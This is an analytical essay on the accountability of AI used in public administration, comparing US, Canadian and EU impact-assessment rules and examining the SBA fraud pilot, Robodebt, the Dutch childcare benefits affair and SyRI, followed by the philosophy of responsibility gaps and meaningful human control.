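Suppose a system has a raw score of 56%, which puts it at Level III. If the department earns 80% of the mitigation points, the score falls to 47.6% and the system drops to Level II. With 79% of the points, it stays at Level III. Any raw score between just over 50% and about 59% can drop a level this way. Rewarding precautions is reasonable, but a single answer about consultation, for example, could decide whether a person has to make the final decision, even though the effect on applicants is the same. The Danish Business Authority's objection to automatic scoring applies here too.

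Departments also answer the questions about their own projects, so they can be as lenient as American agencies. But their answers are much easier to check, because a department must publish the completed assessment and a critic can dispute a particular answer, such as one stating that the effects of a refused benefit are brief. A bare statement that a system is not "a principal basis" is much harder to dispute.

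### European duties and their later start

The EU's AI Act is binding law, and legislators wrote its list of high-risk purposes. The list includes deciding who qualifies for essential public benefits, assessing individuals' creditworthiness, and several uses in policing and migration. The provider first classifies a system by its intended purpose. A system on the list can be exempt from the high-risk class if it does only a minor or preparatory task and does not materially influence the outcome. This exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, whereas a "principal basis" test could exclude such a system.

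An agency that uses a high-risk system must provide the human oversight described earlier, follow the provider's instructions, and check that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must also keep the system's logs for at least six months and tell people when the system helps make decisions about them.

Public bodies must assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use most high-risk systems. They must describe how and how often they will use the system, who may be affected, which harms are likely, how people will oversee it, and what they will do if something goes wrong, including how they will handle complaints. They send the results to a market surveillance authority, the regulator that enforces the Act. The Act requires an agency to describe the risks but sets no level of risk at which it must abandon the project, so whether a risky project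 is stopped depends largely on whether the regulator reads the assessment and objects.

Public authorities must also register their use of high-risk systems in an EU database, and may not use a system that the provider has failed to register. Entries on policing, migration and asylum go into a section the public can't see, although people have few other ways of finding out about systems used in these areas.

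These duties do not bind agencies yet. Under the June 2026 amendments, which came from the "digital omnibus" package, they start on 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Systems that public authorities already use by then generally have until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless a significant design change brings them under the law sooner. The Act's bans, for example on certain kinds of social scoring, have applied since February 2025. Each member state decides how far its own public authorities can be fined.

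The delay is partly justified, because the technical standards that providers were meant to follow were late. It also means nobody can yet say from experience whether the European assessment works better than the Canadian or American one.

### Registers and statements with fewer duties

Some governments rely mainly on publication. Through its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, the UK government asks central departments to publish a record for each tool that significantly influences decisions about the public or interacts directly with the public. The standard is policy, not statute, and doesn't sort tools into risk classes. Claimants can learn from DWP's record for its Universal Credit advances model that the model exists, but not how it was built.

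The Dutch national register contained only about 5% of the AI systems that the Netherlands Court of Audit counted in 2024. Amsterdam's out-of-date entry for Smart Check suggests that existing entries also need checking.

Australia puts more emphasis on the agency's organisation. Under version 2.0 of its policy for AI in government, agencies name an accountable official, adopt a strategic position on AI, keep a register of uses and publish a transparency statement. APS AI Tracker's *Department of Social Services* follows one department's statement over time. In January 2026 most of the department's items were still in development, with due dates running to December. By July it had published a strategy and appointed a chief AI officer, and in September it disclosed a tool that transcribes handwritten applications to the National Redress Scheme, with staff checking the text against the original.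 The tracker's summaries, which a language model writes, don't always agree, and one describes the register of uses as "substantially implemented" while another describes it as "planned". The register is internal, so it can help the department manage its systems but doesn't inform applicants.

### One fraud tool under three sets of rules

Suppose a government agency has lent money to small businesses and wants software to find fraud. The software scores each loan, investigators review those with high scores, and the agency may suspend a borrower during the investigation.

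| Question | United States | Canada | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the strict duties apply? | Presumably, if the score is a principal basis for what happens next | Yes, if a department uses the score to support a decision about the borrower | Probably not, for business loans |
| What sets their extent? | One class with seven minimum practices | The questionnaire's four levels | The list of high-risk purposes |
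| Does it help to call the tool a pilot? | Yes, if the chief AI officer certifies it | Not if staff use it on real borrowers | It makes little difference if the tool isn't high-risk |
| What would the public see? | An inventory entry | The completed assessment | Possibly nothing under the AI Act |

The AI Act has the strongest legal force, but it probably doesn't classify this tool as high-risk. Its category for creditworthiness excludes systems that detect financial fraud, and a business loan doesn't fit easily under "essential public assistance benefits". The result could change if the police used the tool to profile suspects, and a model that screened applicants for welfare would very probably be high-risk. European data protection law would still cover sole traders and other identifiable people. A fixed list is harder for an agency to reinterpret than a general phrase, but it can omit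 a use its drafters didn't consider.

In Canada, the tool's level would depend on the answers about its effects. If a suspension lasts a few days, a department could reasonably choose answers that lead to Level II. If it cuts a firm off from credit for months, the effects may be hard to reverse, and the answers should lead towards Level III. The directive does not cover Crown corporations, the state-owned companies that run some Canadian loan programmes.

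In the United States, whether the duties apply depends on which decisions or actions the score is a basis for. An investigator who finds forged payslips has an independent reason to recover the money. But the score may be the only reason the agency examined that borrower rather than another, and if the suspension comes before the investigation, the score is also the main reason for the suspension. OMB's definition covers "decisions or actions", so an agency should assess the score's role separately for the investigation, the suspension and the final finding.

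### The Small Business Administration's pilot

A dispute of this kind arose at the US Small Business Administration (SBA). In September 2026 its inspector general published Report 26-15, a review of how the agency was following OMB's rules. According to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026), the inspector general paid special attention to a pilot meant to detect fraud in the SBA's pandemic loans to small firms, and believed that it met OMB's definition of high-impact. SBA managers disagreed, although the model might flag loans as fraudulent.

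The inspector general has the better case. Fraud detection and loans both appear on OMB's list, and an accusation of fraud can have serious consequences for a borrower. The managers could answer that staff would investigate before acting, but they would have to show this from how the agency handled flagged loans. The pilot was missing from the agency's public inventory, although the federal inventory is supposed to include pilots. The SBA also had no process for identifying high-impact uses and had not convened its AI governance board, so its managers' view rested on little beyond their own judgement.

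The managers may not have needed to deny that the pilot was high-impact, because they could have claimed the exemption for pilots. The chief AI officer would then have had to sign off on it and the agency would have had to record it centrally. Expanding the pilot later without an impact assessment would also have been much harder.

The pilot seems to have grown. FedScoop connects it with a $300,000 contract that the SBA signed with Palantir in January 2026 for a "Fraud Prevention Pilot and Bootcamp". In July the SBA announced that it was expanding its work with the company. *SBA Widens Palantir Deployment to Hunt Pandemic Loan Fraud* (Smith, 2026) reports that by then the agency had suspended more than 150,000 borrowers tied to $10 billion in suspected fraud. These totals don't show how many of the borrowers the software selected or how many turned out to have done nothing wrong, which are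 figures that monitoring under OMB's rules ought to produce.

The SBA had been slow to report its use of AI before. MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns* (2026) reports that GAO found the agency had published none of the required inventories from 2021 through 2024. Its first, in March 2026, listed seven uses, none of them high-impact. The agency has agreed to all six of the inspector general's recommendations, which include gathering information on its uses of AI at least once a year and setting up a process to identify high-impact ones. The inspector general will close the recommendations once the agency provides evidence that it has carried them out. The SBA's inventory left out the pilot, so discovering the problem took an inspector with access to the agency and its managers.

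### What do registers leave out?

A complete register can still leave out what readers most need to know. Canada published its first federal AI register in November 2025, and Das and colleagues analysed all 409 systems in it, from 42 departments and agencies. The entries cover each system's purpose, users, status, data sources, developer and supplier, but Das and colleagues found that the entries systematically obscure how staff use their discretion, what training they need and how they deal with uncertain results. The register thus presents AI as reliable equipment and gives readers little help in contesting a decision.

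According to the study, departments use 86% of the systems internally, for efficiency, but an internal system can still affect the public. The loan-fraud tool, for example, would probably count as internal because only staff see its scores. Das and colleagues examined the register, not the systems themselves, so a missing description of staff training doesn't show that staff are untrained. The study also relies on the researchers' interpretation of short texts, and they did not calculate how often they agreed when coding them. Readers can still easily check the central point by opening an entry and looking for what an official does when the system is unsure.

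International comparisons show a similar gap between adopting rules and applying them. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) assessed 135 countries and jurisdictions and found that 126 had made a commitment to responsible AI. But where a framework was active, it found evidence of implementation in only 55% of cases, and in 45% in the Global South. Fewer than one country in five requires its government to disclose its own algorithmic systems, and only 28 have set up independent oversight bodies.

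These figures cover AI policy in general, including rules for companies, so they don't measure how well public agencies comply. They also depend on evidence that researchers could find, so a government that publishes little will look worse than one that does the same but publishes more. The data end in September 2025, before Canada's register appeared. In a foreword to the index, Robert Opp of the United Nations Development Programme cautions against reading low scores as a lack of ambition, since many governments are short of money, technical staff and bargaining power with suppliers.

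### What a contract has to secure

Bargaining power matters in rich countries too, because agencies buy many of their systems. Brookings found that contractors had worked on 63% of the AI uses for which American agencies gave development details, and on 72% of those in full deployment. Agencies often need information from the supplier to carry out their legal duties. A duty to test a system or explain its data is hard to meet if the contract doesn't oblige the supplier to help. The Dutch passport office had this problem when it could not tell whether its photo checker still worked.

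The agency needs to know what data the supplier used, what the system can't do, and when the supplier intends to change it. OMB encourages American agencies to document these things, but mostly uses the words "should" and "where practicable". It also asks agencies to share their custom-built code with each other unless a contract forbids it. An agency can therefore remove its duty to share by signing such a contract before anyone has considered whether the restriction is justified.

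When an agency has no access to an AI system's code, model or data, OMB requires it to test the system from the outside. The agency can send questions to the system and observe the answers, or give test cases to the supplier and receive the results. The second method is much weaker because the supplier can see the cases and may adjust the system to do well on them, a risk OMB warns about in its advice on buying AI. An agency can reduce this risk by holding back a second set of cases and running them itself, if the contract allows independent tests and lets the agency publish the results.

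Canada's directive goes further by requiring the government to keep the right to access and test proprietary software that a department uses for automated decisions. This right covers audits, investigations and court cases, and the government must also be able to let outside experts examine the software. The supplier must deliver every released version to the department, so an auditor can examine the version used for a disputed decision. This delivery requirement suits software that a department installs, but is harder to apply to a language model that runs on the supplier's computers. In that case, the department may have to settle for a promise to keep an old version available.

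OMB tells agencies to stop using a high-impact system that doesn't meet the minimum practices. An agency can't easily do that if the supplier holds its data in a format nobody else can read, or if the staff who used to do the work have left. OMB advises agencies to keep sufficient rights to their data, including any improvements to it, and to consider contract terms that prevent lock-in. The contract should also state what help the supplier will give during a handover and what the agency owes if it has to stop early. Otherwise, the official who decides whether a system is compliant knows that finding it noncompliant will halt the service.

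All these terms are much easier to obtain before the agency signs. According to MeriTalk, a companion memorandum on purchasing, M-25-22, tells American agencies to make an initial determination of whether a system is likely to have high-impact uses. Yet FAS, a science policy organisation in Washington, found that agencies and suppliers struggled to tell when in a purchase to carry out the risk and impact assessments. Agencies should do a first version before choosing a supplier, when they can still write their needs into the contract or walk away. An agency that begins with a small pilot contract, as the SBA appears to have done, should settle the terms for full use then too, because it may already depend on the supplier by the time it wants to expand.

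## What can a person do about a decision made with AI?

In most democracies, people can appeal against an official decision whether or not software helped to make it. But an appeal usually corrects only one person's case. In Australia's Robodebt scheme and the Dutch childcare benefits affair, people appealed for years while the agencies went on treating others the same way. The agencies stopped only after test cases, journalists and parliaments put pressure on each scheme as a whole.

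### What a challenge requires

People can't object to an AI system if they don't know the agency used one. For example, when DWP's fraud model marks a claimant's request as high risk, the claimant never finds out. People also need reasons specific enough to challenge. They can use a payslip to disprove "you earned too much in March", but they have no way to answer "your risk score was high".

The person must then reach someone who can change the decision, not a helpline worker who can only read it off a screen. The agency should also stop the harm while the appeal is pending. If it takes a disputed debt out of next month's benefit, the claimant may lose their home before winning the appeal. After a successful appeal, somebody has to look for other people with the same problem.

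Appeals correct few mistakes. Suppose an agency wrongly refuses 10,000 people. If half of them suspect a mistake, a fifth of those appeal, and 80% of appeals succeed, the agency corrects 800 decisions and leaves 9,200 wrong. Even if every appeal succeeded, it would correct only 1,000. Tracing the fault behind a single successful appeal could help all 10,000 people.

### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019 the Australian government used an automated scheme to recover supposed overpayments of benefits. Entitlement depended on what people earned each fortnight, but the tax office supplied annual incomes, so the software divided the year's income evenly across the fortnights.

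Suppose a student claims benefit for 13 fortnights while earning nothing, then works for the other 13 fortnights of the year and earns A$26,000. In simplified terms, the benefit is A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. The student was entitled to A$6,500 and received that amount. Averaging makes it look as if they earned A$1,000 every fortnight, which would entitle them to only A$50 a fortnight, or A$650 in total. The software then calculates a debt of A$5,850 that doesn't exist.

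Anyone can follow this calculation, so explainability alone would not have prevented Robodebt. A clearer letter might have helped some people spot the mistake, but even a perfect explanation of averaging would not have given the government a right to the money. In an overview, APRA (2024), Australia's financial regulator, notes the Royal Commission's finding that the scheme produced inaccurate results and broke the income rules in the Social Security Act.

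*Accountability and justice*, a report calling for that commission, estimates that the government raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, an average of roughly A$4,000 each. The government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors. The Independent reports that the scheme affected more than 440,000 people and was linked to multiple suicides.

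Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes existing controls on the scheme, including several inquiries by oversight bodies and numerous decisions in which the first tier of the appeals tribunal ruled against income averaging. But those decisions settled only the cases before the tribunal. The department kept averaging other people's incomes and did not appeal, although an appeal would have led to a more authoritative ruling. "Vulnerability indicators" were meant to exclude some people from the scheme or get them more help, but staff applied them inconsistently and they often lapsed. The scheme also expected recipients to disprove their debts, and some could not respond because of disability or distress.

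In November 2019 the government conceded a test case in the Federal Court and said it would stop raising debts based solely on averaged income. It settled a class action in 2020 and reduced every debt that relied on averaging to zero, according to *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Prime Minister Albanese quoted the commission's description of the scheme as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". After a further settlement in 2025, The Independent put total redress at about A$2.4 billion, including A$1.76 billion in cancelled and refunded debts.

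### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority paid childcare benefit in advance and checked later whether parents were entitled to it. For years before 2019, it could demand back a whole year's benefit from parents who had not paid or documented a small part of their childcare costs. It also wrongly treated many of them as fraudsters. About 69,500 parents had applied for redress by the deadline at the end of 2023, according to a progress report on Officiële Bekendmakingen, the Dutch government's publications site. The authorities have recognised over 42,000 as victims, a figure cited in a debate in the Eerste Kamer, the upper house of parliament.

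AI played a part in choosing whom to investigate. From 2013 the tax authority scored applications with a model that learned from past cases, and one of its indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Case workers examined the high-scoring applications without learning why they had scored high. However, the strict repayment rule caused much of the harm, and staff also applied it to parents they had found in other ways. A fair model would therefore have changed how the harm was distributed, but parents would still have been harmed.

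Parents could go to court, but until October 2019 the Council of State, the highest court for these disputes, upheld the all-or-nothing reading of the law. Many parents also could not get their complete files. In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the tax authority's treatment of a group of parents, but could not order it to pay them. The government resigned in January 2021, after a parliamentary inquiry described the affair as an unprecedented injustice.

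One family's case shows why suspending recovery early matters. The tax authority reclaimed large sums from a mother for 2007 and for 2011 to 2017, and deducted part of the money from her housing, health and child benefits. Blik op nieuws' *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden* reports that on 25 November 2026 the Hague District Court held the state liable to her children as well as to her. The court found that the family's severe hardship had been foreseeable and that the state should have considered the children's interests. It stressed that the case was exceptional and did not establish liability to every affected child.

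### Seven years of repair

Every recognised parent receives at least €30,000. Figures given to the Eerste Kamer in March 2026 show that, after a full assessment, about 60% received that minimum, 40% received more, and the average was about €40,400. Those who received more therefore got about €56,000 on average. The total came to over €1.7 billion by the end of 2025. The government also cancelled public debts and paid off arrears on private ones for nearly all the parents who qualified, according to a ministerial answer on Officiële Bekendmakingen.

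It also suspended debt collection for about 100,000 people and began restarting it in stages in April 2024. Another answer on Officiële Bekendmakingen shows that about half of the applicants who got this pause turned out not to be victims. Including them seems reasonable if it protected the rest, since a pause only delays a valid debt. But the debts remained, and the minister accepted that parents may have lost track of what they owed.

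Compensation for further losses, such as damage to health, is much slower because someone has to examine each family's history. Parents can apply through a government website, where they can get an offer within a month, or tell their story to a foundation, SGH, which takes about three times as long. Four in five choose SGH. Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026) reports that SGH was completing about 300 cases a month in September but needed to complete at least 675 a month to meet the government's end-of-2027 target. At the September rate, the work would take until about the middle of 2029. A year's delay would cost around €200 million, according to Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026).

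Parents can ask a court to set a deadline when a compensation decision is overdue. The Council of State announced on 2 December that it could not determine a realistic deadline for these cases, so it would keep giving the agency, Dienst Toeslagen, the standard two weeks (Raad van State, *Geen realistische beslistermijn vast te stellen bij besluiten Dienst Toeslagen op aanvragen*, 2026). The agency will presumably miss many of these deadlines, but they at least let parents seek penalty payments.

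Another ruling concerned what an agency must disclose about its records. The tax authority had labelled some parents as responsible for their debts through "intent or gross negligence", which could block a personal repayment plan. A woman who suspected she had this label applied for the related compensation. The agency replied that it had found no record of the label, and she had no way to check. According to Raad van State's *Dienst Toeslagen moet meer informatie geven over bestaan ‘Opzet/Grove Schuld’-kwalificatie bij hersteloperatie* (2026), the agency need not hand over its whole recovery file in such cases. But if the file contains nothing about a repayment arrangement, the agency must show how it searched and in which systems. People who suspect that a model scored them face the same difficulty, and a similar duty on agencies would help them.

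### What European law offers the individual

Article 22 of the GDPR bars decisions based solely on automated processing if they have a legal or similarly significant effect on a person. The National Law Review mentions exceptions for consent and for contracts. Public agencies are more likely to rely on a third exception, which covers decisions authorised by a law that provides suitable safeguards.

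Article 22 may still apply when an official at an agency makes the final decision. In 2023 the Court of Justice of the EU rejected a similar argument from SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores, which said that the banks using its scores made the decisions. The court's summary, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), explains that a score is itself an automated decision if clients such as banks give it a determining role. The test in the ruling itself, which the law firm Michalsons quotes, is whether the third party "draws strongly" on the score. The case then returned to a German court, which had to decide whether national law contained a valid exception.

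The same reasoning could apply when one public body sends fraud scores to another whose staff nearly always follow them. It applies less well when the score only selects files for a genuine investigation. The claimant would then have to show that the selection itself significantly affected them, which is easier if payments stop for three months than if they arrive a day late.

A case about a €10-a-month mobile phone contract settled what an explanation must contain. An Austrian operator had refused a customer the contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice's summary, states that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm isn't enough, but it could be appropriate to tell the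 customer how far different data would have changed the result. If the company claims the information contains trade secrets, it must give that information to the regulator or court, which weighs the competing interests.

Even with an opaque system, an agency can explain what would have changed a decision by altering one fact and running the model again. Telling an applicant "You would have passed with €200 more income a month" lets them check the recorded income, but it doesn't show that the model was right to require the extra €200. The duty to describe the principles "actually applied" is more demanding and may be hard to meet for an agency that uses a neural network.

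Article 22 may change. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that under the European Commission's proposal the article would no longer be written as a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that an early compromise text among member states dropped the change. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the member states agreed on their negotiating position in October 2026 and must now negotiate with the European Parliament.

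### Challenging the system itself: SyRI

The Dutch government's System Risk Indication (SyRI) combined records from public bodies, including those on benefits, taxes and debts, to identify people who might be committing fraud. The state kept the risk model secret and did not tell people when SyRI flagged them, so hardly anyone could have brought an ordinary appeal. Several organisations and two individuals challenged the legislation instead.

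In February 2020 the Hague District Court ruled that the legislation governing SyRI, a Dutch government system for detecting fraud, violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but found that the legislation did not strike a fair balance because the system was too opaque and difficult to verify. It did not decide whether SyRI's reports were automated decisions under the GDPR. The claimants did not have to prove that SyRI had been wrong about anyone. The ruling ended SyRI's use for everyone but did not compensate people whom the system had already flagged.

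### British and Australian reforms

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxes the rules Britain inherited from Article 22. It allows organisations to make significant decisions without meaningful human involvement on most legal grounds, with tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records. Organisations must tell people about the decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and provide human intervention. These safeguards could work well for a confident applicant with time to spare. They would do less for people like the Robodebt recipients who could not answer the letters, because the person affected has to challenge the decision or ask for human intervention.

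Australia's Royal Commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automated government decisions and a body to monitor and audit them. The government accepted this in principle and began consulting on the framework in late 2024. It has also replaced its appeals tribunal with one that has a special panel for cases of wider importance, which might stop a department from quietly losing the same argument repeatedly. From 10 December 2026, privacy policies must describe the kinds of significant decisions in which computer programs use personal information. These general descriptions will help researchers and lawyers, but claimants won't learn from them that a program handled their case.

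### Should courts defer to an audited system?

A judge who hears a challenge to an AI system usually can't tell whether the model is any good. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) proposes that American courts ask whether the agency has had the model properly audited. Caputo rejects simply asking the agency to explain each result, because that encourages the agency to make up a plausible story afterwards.

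The agency would keep a "Model and System Dossier" as part of the official record that courts review. Caputo suggests nine parts, with more detail for systems that can do more harm. The right-hand column shows how a claimant might use each part.

| Part of the dossier | What a claimant could look for |
|---|---|
| Purpose and role in the decision | Whether staff use their discretion in practice |
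| Origin of the data | Past decisions that may carry old biases |
| Performance tests | Higher error rates for people like the claimant |
| Stress tests | Known weaknesses that the agency left in place |
| Monitoring plan | Warning signs that nobody followed up |
| Available explanations | Known limits of the reasons given |
| Change log | Differences between the tested version and the one used |
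| Governance | The official responsible for the system |
| Supplier's terms | Information the agency can't obtain |

If the agency also tests and monitors the system and gets independent verification, courts would presume that the technical side of its decision was reasonable. Caputo calls this "deference to audit". A claimant could still win by identifying a specific flaw, such as a bias the tests had missed, but not by arguing that AI is untrustworthy in general. If an update significantly changed the results, the factors behind them or the effects on particular groups, the agency would have to revise the dossier, give notice and explain the expected effects.

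Caputo proposes combining audit units inside agencies with external checks by GAO and inspectors general, plus a central reviewer for high-impact systems. Caputo accepts that internal auditors may lack independence. The external bodies would need more technical staff, and they would need agencies to cooperate, which GAO could not rely on in its DOGE audit.

A court could uphold a wrong decision because the agency followed good procedure. Suppose an audited system refuses 100,000 claims and 98% of the refusals are correct. The dossier may contain nothing about the 2,000 people wrongly refused, and a court that presumes the system is reasonable could easily presume that their refusals were correct too. Courts should therefore presume only that the agency was entitled to use the system, and decide from the claimant's own evidence whether the refusal was correct.

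Caputo's presumption covers only technical matters, so a court would still have decided for itself whether the law allowed Robodebt's income averaging. But an audit that checked only the software's arithmetic would have passed it, because the arithmetic was correct. To find the errors, auditors would have had to compare a sample of debts with people's actual payslips.

Caputo also considers the complaint that the proposal adds procedure to an already slow government. Caputo replies that one audit can support many decisions, so the cost of oversight should rise more slowly than the complexity of the systems, but admits that the proposal fails if audit costs rise just as fast. Nobody has tried it yet, so there is no evidence either way.

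### Individual appeals or collective remedies?

Appeals suit mistakes about one person's circumstances, such as a missing payslip or a misread medical letter, but they are a poor way to correct a faulty rule. The average Robodebt debt was about A$4,000, so many recipients would have spent more on a lawyer than they could win, and even those who won did not stop the scheme. A class action spreads the legal cost over thousands of people and makes it more expensive for the government to continue a faulty scheme.

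A weakness of collective remedies is that they treat different people alike. The Dutch minimum of €30,000 reached parents much faster than a full assessment could have, but it was too little for the 40% who were later awarded more. Assessing everyone individually would have been more precise, but parents would have waited for years. Paying a minimum first and assessing further losses afterwards seems the best compromise, provided there are enough staff to do the assessments.

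Courts also have to choose how much to undo. Caputo warns that cancelling every decision a flawed system has made could leave millions of people uncertain of where they stand, including many whom the flaw did not affect. Sending the matter back to the agency for correction may often be better, though cancellation may be necessary if the system has systematically refused eligible people.

Without waiting for a court, agencies could treat each successful appeal as a possible sign of a software fault, find out whether the software contributed, and suspend recovery in similar cases. Those cases are fairly easy to find when the software uses a written rule, because the agency can search for everyone the rule was applied to. Australia was able to cancel the debts based on averaged income without first asking each person to prove what they had earned. With an opaque model, the agency can run old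 cases through a corrected version and have staff re-examine those where the result changes, but only if it has kept the original inputs and results.

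## Who is responsible when a controlled system does harm?

A successful appeal can restore a benefit without settling who was at fault for stopping it. Suppose a council uses a model that recommends which housing benefits to stop. It recommends stopping one man's benefit because he has not answered two letters. A case worker approves the recommendation, and the man, who has been in hospital for six weeks, loses his flat. The model stayed within its limits, the case worker followed the procedure, and the council had tested the model. Perhaps nobody deserves much blame, but the council still has to explain what happened and put it right. The people who chose the model and its limits usually bear more responsibility than the case worker.

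### Matthias's argument for a gap

People used to have a fairly simple way of deciding who was responsible for what a machine did, which *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) illustrates with a candle. Someone who burns down their house while using a candle in the ordinary way is responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because nobody expects candles to do that. Operators learn from instructions, written or not, what a machine will do, which gives them control of it and therefore responsibility for it.

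Matthias argues that this breaks down when machines learn:

1. It is fair to hold a person responsible for what a machine does only if that person knew the relevant facts and had enough control.
2. A learning machine's behaviour depends on what it has picked up from data or experience, so neither its manufacturer nor its operator can predict it well enough to have that control.
3. For some of the harm such machines do, it is therefore unfair to hold anyone responsible.
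4. Society won't give these machines up, because simpler ones can't do the same work, so it faces a responsibility gap.

In one of Matthias's examples, a lift system that learns traffic patterns in an office building leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the executive misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can reply that the lifts have changed their own settings since installation. It might also prove that waiting times will eventually approach the best possible average, but the lifts learn by trial and error, so they will make mistakes while they learn.

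Matthias's argument is strongest for systems that keep learning in use, as the lifts do, but many agencies' models don't. The Danish Business Authority keeps its models fixed between retrainings, so its staff can test the version they will actually use. Matthias would answer that people still can't read what a neural network has learned and can only infer it from tests. That is true, but the agency still has more control than the lift manufacturer had. AI agents are closer to Matthias's worst case because they act where their makers can't watch them. *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) points out that agents already delete databases, advise patients and generate legal documents, and that nobody can simply take back a wrong result.

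### Is it enough that someone chose the risk?

Some people deny that there is a responsibility gap. They think that anyone who knowingly deploys an unpredictable system is responsible for that choice, and so for what follows. Similarly, a driver who speeds through a village is responsible for hitting a child, even if the driver couldn't foresee which child would step into the road.

The council is in a similar position. If it stops 5,000 benefits a year on the model's advice and 2% of those decisions are wrong, about 100 people will lose money they are entitled to. The council knows there will be some such people, even though it can't name them in advance. Matthias dismisses such statistics in a footnote because they don't guarantee against errors. This seems too quick, since people often answer for risks even when they could have known only how frequently harm would occur. A council that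 makes no effort to find the 100 people has chosen to leave those errors uncorrected.

Matthias partly anticipates the objection. In other footnotes, he accepts that a manufacturer may be responsible for selling risky lifts without a proper warning, and that society sometimes adopts a risky technology because it expects the benefits to outweigh the risks. But he treats responsibility for selling a risky machine as separate from responsibility for a particular error.

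The best defence of that separation is that taking a risk can be reasonable. Suppose case workers wrongly stopped 300 people's benefits each year, and the model cut this to 100. It would be odd to blame anyone for choosing the model, even though 100 people still wrongly lose their benefits. The speeding driver is to blame because speeding was reckless, so the objection closes the gap only when an agency was careless in deploying a system. Even a careful agency can't rely on this defence for long. The first time it cuts off a tenant during a hospital stay may be bad luck, but by the tenth complaint it knows about the problem.

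### Many hands

Public organisations had trouble finding the responsible person long before they used AI. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands, because so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to say who is responsible for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that people and machines now share tasks and affect one another, which makes it even harder to reconstruct what went wrong.

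In the housing example, a supplier built the model, data scientists chose its threshold, a committee approved it, a manager decided how many files each case worker should review, and the case worker approved the stop. Each decision may have seemed sensible given what that person expected of the others. The data scientists accepted some false alarms because they expected case workers to catch them. The manager allowed four minutes per file on the assumption that the model had already done the hard part.

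In Matthias's responsibility gap, nobody has enough control, whereas in the problem of many hands, the people involved have enough control together but not individually. The problem of many hands can occur with software that anyone can read, so making a model more transparent or predictable won't solve it. The agency also has to record who decided what and make somebody responsible for checking that the parts fit together.

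Thompson rejected holding only the person at the top responsible, because that person often had no way of knowing about the problem. He also rejected holding everyone responsible, because then nobody in particular has to change anything.

### What makes human control meaningful?

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) aims to prevent responsibility gaps through design. The term "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where many governments and campaigners supported the principle but lacked a detailed account of what it meant. Having a person present isn't enough. Someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on is part of the process but doesn't meaningfully control it.

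Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's theory adapts an account of free will by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people can be responsible for their actions even if those actions have causes. Responsibility requires "guidance control", which means that the process leading to the action must respond to reasons and must be the person's own. Someone with severe agoraphobia may see a good reason to go out and help a person in the street but be unable to do it, so the process doesn't respond to reasons. A brainwashed person's behaviour may respond to reasons, but the process behind it isn't their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend both requirements from one person's mind to an arrangement of people and machines.

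The first requirement becomes the tracking condition, which says that the arrangement must respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances and to the facts that bear on them. "Tracking" comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a belief counts as knowledge only if it would have been different had the facts been different. Suppose a tennis fan sees Federer win match point on television and believes that he is this year's Wimbledon champion. Federer did win this year, but the broadcaster was showing last year's final. The fan is right by luck, and would have believed the same thing if Federer had lost. A classifier can be right by luck too. One program distinguished wolves from huskies based on whether there was snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

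The second requirement becomes the tracing condition. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must be in a position to understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may justifiably hold them responsible for those effects. "Tracing" means following responsibility back in time. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a crash when it happens, but is responsible because of the earlier decision to drink. If someone secretly drugged the driver's tea, that person is responsible instead.

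One person has to meet both parts of the tracing condition, so a group can fail it even if its members together have all the necessary understanding. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will answer for its use, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon.

### The official who approves the recommendation

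The council could test for tracking by sending pairs of files through its process that are identical except that one contains a letter from a hospital. If the model has no information about illness, it will make the same recommendation for both, but the process as a whole can still pass if the case worker reads the letter and keeps the benefit going. The council would need many such pairs, covering circumstances such as bereavement and wrong addresses, and would have to decide how often the process must get them right. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set no general threshold because the right one depends on the purpose and the setting.

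They also leave open whose reasons count. In one of their examples, a commander carries out an unlawful attack by knowingly using a weapon that can't comply with the laws of war. They count the weapon as under meaningful human control because it does what the commander wants, and the commander is clearly guilty. Robodebt might also pass on that reading, since the software averaged people's incomes as the government intended. A public agency should use a stricter standard, in which the relevant reasons include at least those the law requires officials to consider, and Robodebt fails that standard.

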